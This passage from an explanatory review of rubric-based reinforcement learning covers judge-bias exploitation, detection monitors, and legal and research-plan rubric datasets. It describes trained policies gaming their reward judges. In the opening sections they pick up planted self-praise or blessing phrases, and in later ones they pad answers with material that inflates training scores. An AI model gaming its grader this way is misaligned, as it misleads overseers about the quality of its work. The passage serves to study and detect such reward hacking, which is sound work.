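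How soon the policy exploited a feature depended on how often that feature appeared in good answers early in training. On HealthBench, phrases of blessing were about equally common in good and poor answers, and the policy began to exploit them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so training initially worked against it, and the policy didn't exploit it until step 460. By this logic, a real judge's bias toward long answers would be among the first a policy exploits, because long answers are often more complete.

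A bias that the policy discovers late can still do the most harm. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The run with a planted bias toward blessings ended at 43.2, but the run with one toward self-praise fell to 36.1. A developer who stopped checking after 400 steps would have missed the self-praise. The planted bonus is probably much larger than most real biases, so these runs are a better guide to the order in which a policy finds biases than to how quickly it finds them.

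Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of exploitation in ordinary training logs, without access to the separate rubric score. It compares early and late answers, proposes a shortcut that may have spread, and then narrows down when it began. Its best version detected all six cases and was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six, because self-praise in a single answer may look harmless until it appears everywhere.

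### Warning signs

| Sign | What it points to | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises while a stronger panel's score stalls or falls | The policy is exploiting the judge's errors | Read the newly credited criteria that the panel rejects, then change their wording or the judge |
| The self-internalization gap stops closing | The policy has stopped learning what the rubrics ask for | Compare this checkpoint with later ones before training further |
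| Judges prefer the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained one without it | The rubric omits something important, or the scoring rule lets easy criteria outweigh it | Have experts compare a sample of answers without seeing the rubric |
| The gain disappears after a correction for length | Longer answers are collecting more criteria | Add criteria for relevance and false claims, and check whether the extra text is useful |
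| The total rises while one category falls | The category carries too little weight | Reweight it or score categories separately |
| Disclaimers, headings or self-praise spread through the highest-scoring answers | The policy has found a template or a bias in the judge | Delete the feature from some answers and score them again |
| Two rubric-free judges disagree about which policy is better | The result depends on the judges' own preferences | Let experts decide |

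## Two full cases: court judgments and research papers

A short expert answer omits much of the expert's standard, so a rubric generated from it is partly guesswork. Court judgments and research papers are much fuller answers. A judgment rules on the parties' arguments, and a paper explains a method and the experiments that support it. Two projects from December 2025 turned such documents into criteria and used those criteria to train models.

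### From a judgment to a tree of issues

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEGIT, a dataset of 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. The model being trained reads the facts of a case and the plaintiff's claim, then predicts the court's order and explains its reasoning.

In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance contract sued the insurer for payment after a death. The contract covered only accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external. Choking could count as an external cause, but an existing medical condition would not. The court dismissed the claim.

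The rubric for this case is a tree in which each point pairs an argument with the court's conclusion on it. The top point pairs the claim for payment with the court's order. The argument that the contract covers the death is under that claim, and the three conditions are under that argument.

Gemini-2.0-Flash wrote the trees in two passes, one to extract the issues and one to correct common mistakes. It also wrote the description of the facts, using statements from the whole judgment because the "Facts" section often leaves out details that matter later. Using the whole judgment makes the questions answerable, but probably also easier than the task of a lawyer, who starts with disputed evidence rather than a text the court wrote after deciding what to believe.

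The median case has seven issues. Lee and colleagues corrected the 300 test cases by hand but left the 24,106 training cases as the model wrote them. They checked 50 training cases and found 46 fully answerable, three partly answerable and one unanswerable. Of the 306 issues in those 50 cases, 5.2% concerned claims with no basis in the facts, so a policy would have little reason to raise them.

### Ten points for each answer

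A response can earn up to ten points:

- 5 points if its predicted order matches the court's, and none otherwise
- up to 2 points for covering the issues below the top of the tree
- up to 3 points for deciding those issues as the court did

For a tree with N issues below the top,

score = 5 × (1 if the order is right, 0 if not) + 2 × (issues covered / N) + 3 × (issues decided correctly / N)

Suppose a case has four issues, and a response predicts the court's order correctly, covers three of the issues and decides two of them correctly. It scores 5 points for the order, 1.5 for coverage and 1.5 for its decisions, or 8.0 in total. With the wrong order it would score 3.0. A response that guessed the right order without discussing any issue would score 5.0.

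Lee and colleagues gave the order half the points because predicting it is the purpose of the task. The formula doesn't account for the tree's structure, so every issue counts equally. If the court split the question of an external cause into three smaller questions, that condition would count for more than the other two, whether or not it mattered more to the outcome.

Points for issues are most useful when every response gets the court's order wrong. In another case, a company settles its debt to one creditor, and a second creditor sues to cancel the deal because it leaves less money for everyone else. The court can cancel it only if three conditions hold. Gemini-2.5-Flash identified all three and EXAONE-3.5-32B, a Korean model, identified one, but both predicted the wrong order. A reward for the order alone would give both responses zero.

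### Agreement between lawyers and models

Seven Korean lawyers, working in two separate groups, marked the same responses to 44 cases with 300 issues in total. The work took 12.8 hours and cost about $2,400. Lee and colleagues measured agreement on the ten-point scores with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the two groups was 0.87, well above the usual minimum of 0.67. Agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74 for closed models from OpenAI and Google, 0.53 for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 3, and 0.20 for the 4-billion-parameter version.

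These figures depend heavily on the order, because this version of alpha squares the differences between scores. If two raters disagree about whether a response covered and correctly decided one of four issues, their scores differ by up to 1.25 points. If they disagree about the order, their scores differ by 5 points, so that disagreement counts 16 times as much. Lawyers could therefore reach a high alpha while disagreeing about quite a few issues.

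The model judge that Lee and colleagues examined most closely, Gemini-2.0-Flash, was more lenient than the lawyers. It tended to accept concepts that were similar to the court's but legally different, although it was prompted to distinguish strictly between pairs such as ownership and possession. The same loose matching produced many of the false credits in medicine and science.

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree with a form of reference scoring in which the judge read the entire judgment and gave the response a single rating from 0 to 10. The instructions called for 7 points if the response predicted the right order and decided about half the issues correctly, and 3 points if the order was wrong. Those responses would score 7.5 and 2.5 under the tree, so the two scales weigh the order and the issues similarly.

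Model judges agreed with one another more when they used the tree, so the score depends less on the choice of judge. This doesn't show that the tree is more accurate, because judges that are equally lenient will also agree, and Lee and colleagues did not check the 0-to-10 ratings against lawyers' scores.

### Better decisions on fewer issues

Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO, sampling eight responses per case. Gemma-3-27B was the judge during training and Gemini-2.0-Flash scored the final test.

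| Model | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, no further training | 4.02 |
| Gemma-3-4B, rewarded only for the final order | 4.31 |
| Gemma-3-4B, rewarded with the ten-point score | 4.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B, no further training | 4.82 |

The ten-point reward has an advantage in this table because the test uses the same score. But the policy trained with it also predicted more orders correctly than the policy trained only on orders. Partial credit is a likely reason. Each method was run only once. Training with the ten-point reward took more than twice as long, 41.6 hours against 18.6.

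The trained policy covered fewer issues than before, even though the score never directly penalises raising one. In a case with four issues, a response earns 0.5 points for covering an issue even if it decides the issue wrongly. But Lee and colleagues found that a wrong decision on a narrow issue often leads to a wrong decision on the broader issue above it, so raising an issue can lower the score indirectly. If discussing a doubtful issue lowers the chance of getting the order right by more than 10 percentage points, the response loses more on average than the 0.5 points it gains. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to discuss only the issues it found straightforward, but they did not test this explanation.

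Training on long medical rubrics had the opposite effect, increasing coverage but making answers less appropriate. The difference may come from how the rubrics are weighted. In LEGIT, half the points depend on one decision, the court's order, so a policy can't make up for getting it wrong by adding text.

Covering fewer issues may still be a bad result for a lawyer. A client needs to hear about a defence that the other side is likely to raise, even if its outcome is uncertain, and a missing issue is harder to notice than a wrong conclusion. Lee and colleagues avoided this trade-off between coverage and correctness by giving the untrained model ten statutes and precedents from a search. Its score rose by about 0.4 points, and coverage and both kinds of correctness improved. They recommend combining search with training but did not try it.

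### Jurisdiction, discretion and defensible answers

LEGIT's criteria are valid only for Korean law. The conditions for cancelling a debtor's deal differ between Seoul and London, whereas a safe dose of bicarbonate is much the same in both. A model trained on LEGIT's criteria could confidently apply the wrong rule in another country, so a question about law needs to make the jurisdiction clear, or the rubric should give credit for asking about it.

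Discretion is harder to handle, because when the law allows a prison sentence of six months to two years, a court can choose 14 months without implying that 16 would be wrong. To avoid such cases, Lee and colleagues left out all criminal law and any judgment that mentioned compensation for damages, shares of negligence or liability, or payment for pain and suffering. The remaining orders can be marked right or wrong, but these exclusions remove many of the disputes that people take to court.

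*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to search Chinese legal databases before it predicts the law, the charge and the prison term. A model derives the criteria from the agent's own attempts rather than from the court's reasoning. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same case and works out which searches made the difference. For example, if a defendant borrows a phone and runs off with it, searching for the elements of fraud is less useful than searching for whether the victim meant to hand over the property, since that separates fraud from theft.

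This method can produce criteria for how to search, which a judgment can't supply. But an attempt is fully successful only if it matches the exact prison term. If the court had discretion, one attempt may match by luck, and the comparison would then wrongly attribute the match to its searches. Yang and colleagues keep only criteria that also favour the better attempt in other pairs, which should remove some of the criteria that come from lucky matches.

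Many legal questions also have several defensible answers. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Korean Supreme Court decisions that courts cite for the same rule about cancelling a debtor's deals, while each judgment cites only one or two of them. A criterion copied from one judgment would reject most of the correct citations, so LEGIT doesn't score citations. It avoids the wider problem by making the question what the court decided, which has one answer even when good lawyers disagree about what it should have decided. A model trained this way gets no credit for a strong argument that the court rejected.

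### Criteria written by professionals

A lawyer who writes the criteria directly can allow for these complications. In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 realistic questions and 19,356 criteria. The questions cover 114 countries and territories, and the writers were encouraged to hint at the jurisdiction. One category of criteria assesses how a response handles uncertainty. Other criteria penalise irrelevant material, such as a discussion of a section of US tax law that doesn't apply.

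The weights run from −10 to 10. Writers chose one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a number within that level. A second expert reviewed each question and its rubric. An independent expert then accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

Experts agreed less on whether responses met the criteria. On 101 tasks, Cohen's kappa was 0.59 between two experts and 0.61 between GPT-4.1 and the experts. These values aren't comparable with LEGIT's 0.87, which measures agreement on a total score, but they show that professional criteria leave room for judgment even when their writers try to make every item objective.

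Akyürek and colleagues built their collection for testing and did not train a policy on it. Its 500 legal questions have about 9,100 hand-written criteria. LEGIT probably has well over 100,000 issues, and no lawyer wrote them one by one. Hand-written criteria are therefore more practical for checking a trained policy than for producing the reward.

### One legal taxonomy for every question

*LexReward*, from September 2026, takes the opposite approach to LEGIT and applies the same criteria to every question. Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a Chinese legal response into three parts:

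- Style covers legal vocabulary, objective language and sentence structure. A program compares these features with those of real judgments, including an average sentence length of about 65 characters.
- Element covers the people involved, the facts, the statutes and the decision. A model judge scores each from 0 to 1 and averages the four scores.
- Chain covers the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning, and whether it repeats itself. A program scores this when the task prescribes the steps, and a model judge does so otherwise.

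The Element judge doesn't have the reference answer. It is instructed to reward a citation that includes the law's name, the article number and the content of the rule, and to penalise invented details. But it also has to determine whether the article applies. In the insurance case, LEGIT would give it the requirement that the accident be external, while this taxonomy would only instruct it to check for a suitable legal basis.

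These scores often tie, so Cai and colleagues used them to train reward models. They used the criteria to rank five models' answers to each question, then trained Qwen3-8B on the resulting pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. They then trained a separate policy for each of the three parts of the taxonomy. The table shows each policy's score on a benchmark for its part.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
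|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Then GRPO with a simple reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Then GRPO with the legal reward model | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The simple reward measured word overlap with the reference on Style and checked for a correct final answer on the other two. Only the gain on Element is large. It includes a rise in accuracy from 46.8% to 56.7% on sentence length, a task that LEGIT excludes.

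The results don't show that the reward model needed to be specific to law. When choosing the best of five responses, the general reward model Skywork-V2 scored 68.0 on Element, against 66.3 for the legal model, and trailed it by 0.3 points on Chain. Cai and colleagues did not train a policy with Skywork-V2, and such a policy might have done as well as theirs. The legal reward models have a practical advantage over LEGIT because they can score responses to a question that no court has answered.

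### From a paper to a research goal

A research plan has no court to rule on it, and carrying it out can take months. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, instead used published papers to write criteria for plans. Their method has four steps:

1. Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and describes up to three insights that it had not met before.
2. For each insight, it writes a research goal that describes the problem as the researchers originally faced it. It also writes 15 criteria for features that any valid plan must have, leaving out results that nobody could have predicted.
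3. It writes a reference plan, using the paper and the criteria.
4. Claude 4 Sonnet keeps the ten best criteria for each goal and then selects the best goal from each paper.

This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers and 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative subjects, as well as a medical set.

One goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. About half of its criteria repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. The others concern features the goal doesn't mention, such as exploring varied uses of a tool and knowing when to stop revising. One of these requires learning by trial and error, which was probably the paper's own approach. A plan that analysed the tools' source code might work just as well and still fail that criterion.

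### A frozen copy of the policy as judge

The judge during training was a copy of the policy from before training, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It was given the criteria and the reference plan, while the policy was given only the goal. Checking a plan against the criteria is easier than writing the plan, so a model can usefully grade work that it couldn't have produced.

For each criterion, the judge looked for violations of seven general guidelines, including that the plan be specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. A plan met the criterion only if the judge found no violations. The reward was

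r = criteria met / 10 − (1 if the plan broke the format rules, 0 if not)

The main format rule limited plans to 750 words. In early experiments, plans had grown much longer, as answers often do under rubric rewards. The policy could still reason at any length before writing the plan.

The training judge's marks became less reliable as training went on. They kept rising, but after about step 120 the marks from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger judge, stopped improving on some guidelines. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have inflated the training judge's marks. Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100.

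### The experts' preferences

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes allowed per comparison, or 225 hours in total.

| Question | Experts who chose the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which better meets the goal's requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
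| Which investigates more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is some of the best evidence that training on generated rubrics improves work as judged by experts, because the experts compared whole plans rather than only counting criteria. The average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Experts also considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan. But nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only predict how well they would work.

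The two lowest figures suggest that, as in medicine, the policy learned to add material. An experiment with smaller models also suggests this. Three model judges compared plans from a model trained with both the specific criteria and the general guidelines with plans from a model trained with the guidelines alone. They preferred the first model's plans 63.4% of the time, but rated them more feasible only 16.2% of the time. The reward included a guideline against needless cost, but the training judge applied it poorly.

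Human experts took part only in the machine-learning study. For medical plans, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the trained model in 69.1% of comparisons, GPT-5 in 60.7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet in only 28.5%. In machine learning, GPT-5's preferences had matched the experts' most closely and Claude's least, which gives some reason to trust the more positive results, though it is weak evidence about medicine.

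The model judges were also much stricter than the experts on individual criteria. When experts marked a criterion as met in a trained model's plan, the three judges agreed only 29% to 46% of the time. The experts gave credit for points that a plan addressed imperfectly, while the judges checked for any violation of the guidelines. In LEGIT, by contrast, the lawyers were stricter, so the scoring instructions may matter as much as whether a person or a model does the scoring.

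### What the criteria contributed

Goel and colleagues tested parts of the method on Qwen3-4B. For machine-learning goals, they used Claude 4 Sonnet to measure the share of criteria that each model's plans met.

| Source of the plans | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 12.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Reference plans themselves | 24.1% |
| GRPO, general guidelines only | 20.9% |
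| GRPO, specific criteria only | 19.8% |
| GRPO, both | 29.7% |

Training the model to copy the reference plans made it much worse. It picked up their style, down to the same opening word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal. The reference plans were vague summaries of the papers. The criteria from the same papers were far more useful, because GRPO could use them to reward plans better than the summaries.

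The last row has an advantage because Claude marked the plans with both the criteria and the guidelines. But model judges also preferred the combined reward in separate comparisons without the rubric. In another test, giving the judge the reference plan along with the criteria raised the result from 20.0% to 21.7%, so the criteria and guidelines already contained most of the information it needed.

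Much of what the policies learned applied outside the subject they were trained on. A model trained only on medical goals improved by a relative 15% on machine-learning goals and did slightly better on the preprints than the model trained on preprints. Training on detailed criteria seems to teach general habits, such as specifying controls, along with any knowledge of the field.

### Questions that give away the criteria

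Because the question and the criteria come from the same paper, the question can reveal some of the criteria. This problem mostly doesn't arise with ordinary expert answers. If the goal requires a fully automatic method and a criterion checks for full automation, the policy can earn credit by repeating the goal. *PaperGym* reports that a reader could infer between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets from the question alone.

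Its own method takes the question from a paper's aims and background, and the reference answer from that paper's method and experiments. Only 3.7% of the resulting criteria can be inferred from the question. About a third concern experimental design, which earlier datasets mostly left to general guidelines.

Removing all overlap would go too far, because a plan should respect the limits in the goal and policies often produce plans that don't. A criterion is a problem when a plan can meet it by promising automation without explaining how it would work. The judge should catch many such promises if it applies Goel and colleagues' guideline that every part of a plan be specific.

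### A judge with the source document

The judge can also read the original document. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, ICML 2026) used about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection.

GPT-OSS-120B wrote questions that made sense without the source, and five to ten weighted criteria for each. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered from memory and never received the source passage, so it couldn't copy it. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored the policy's answers using both the criteria and the passage. The passage can help the judge recognise a correct statement in different words or notice a claim that the source contradicts.

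On new questions from the same collection, the score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% after supervised fine-tuning. But the same judge produced the training rewards and these test scores, and nobody compared its verdicts with a person's. Reward hacking occurred in other experiments, so some of the 45.6-point gain could come from the model learning what this judge accepts.

Gains were more modest on tests with fixed answers. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond, or 16 more correct answers out of 198, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on a mathematics test. The initial GPQA-Diamond score was about what guessing among four options would give, so part of that gain may come from answering in a more usable form. There was only one training run.

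Bhattarai and colleagues also show how the weights affect the benefit of separate verdicts. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, combining the verdicts divides the variance of the error by

M = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The six positive bicarbonate criteria have weights of 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, so M is 22²/88, or 5.5. A LEGIT case with four issues has nine verdicts, but M is only about 3.5 because the order carries half the points. Giving the most important decision a large weight therefore makes the reward depend more on one verdict. This tradeoff is reasonable in LEGIT because the order is usually easier to check than the issues.

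### The raw material in each document

| | Court judgment | Research paper | Short expert answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | An order, with a ruling on each disputed issue | One method and its results | A dose, a diagnosis or a fact |
| Alternatives | The losing arguments and why they failed | Usually a few comparisons | Rarely any |
| Question | A model must reconstruct it | A model must reconstruct it | Already exists |
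| What the generator adds | Little beyond extraction | Which features any good plan needs | Reasons, priorities and the range of acceptable answers |
| Likely fault in the criteria | They omit issues that no party raised | They favour the paper's own approach | They rest on the generator's own knowledge |

The generator has to invent the least when it works from a court judgment, because the court has already divided the dispute into questions and answered them. A research paper shows that one approach worked, but seldom whether a different one would have failed, so the generator must decide which features were essential. With a one-line answer, such as the one about boric acid, the generator has to supply almost everything in the rubric.

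None of the three supplies weights. Lee and colleagues chose the 5, 2 and 3 points themselves, and Goel and colleagues weighted all ten criteria equally.

The losing arguments may be the most useful part of a judgment. The bicarbonate rubric has no criterion that directly penalises recommending 780 mEq. Suppose one doctor had argued for 780 and another for 150, and a senior physician had ruled for the smaller dose and explained why. That record would give a rubric generator both the dangerous answer and the reason for rejecting it.
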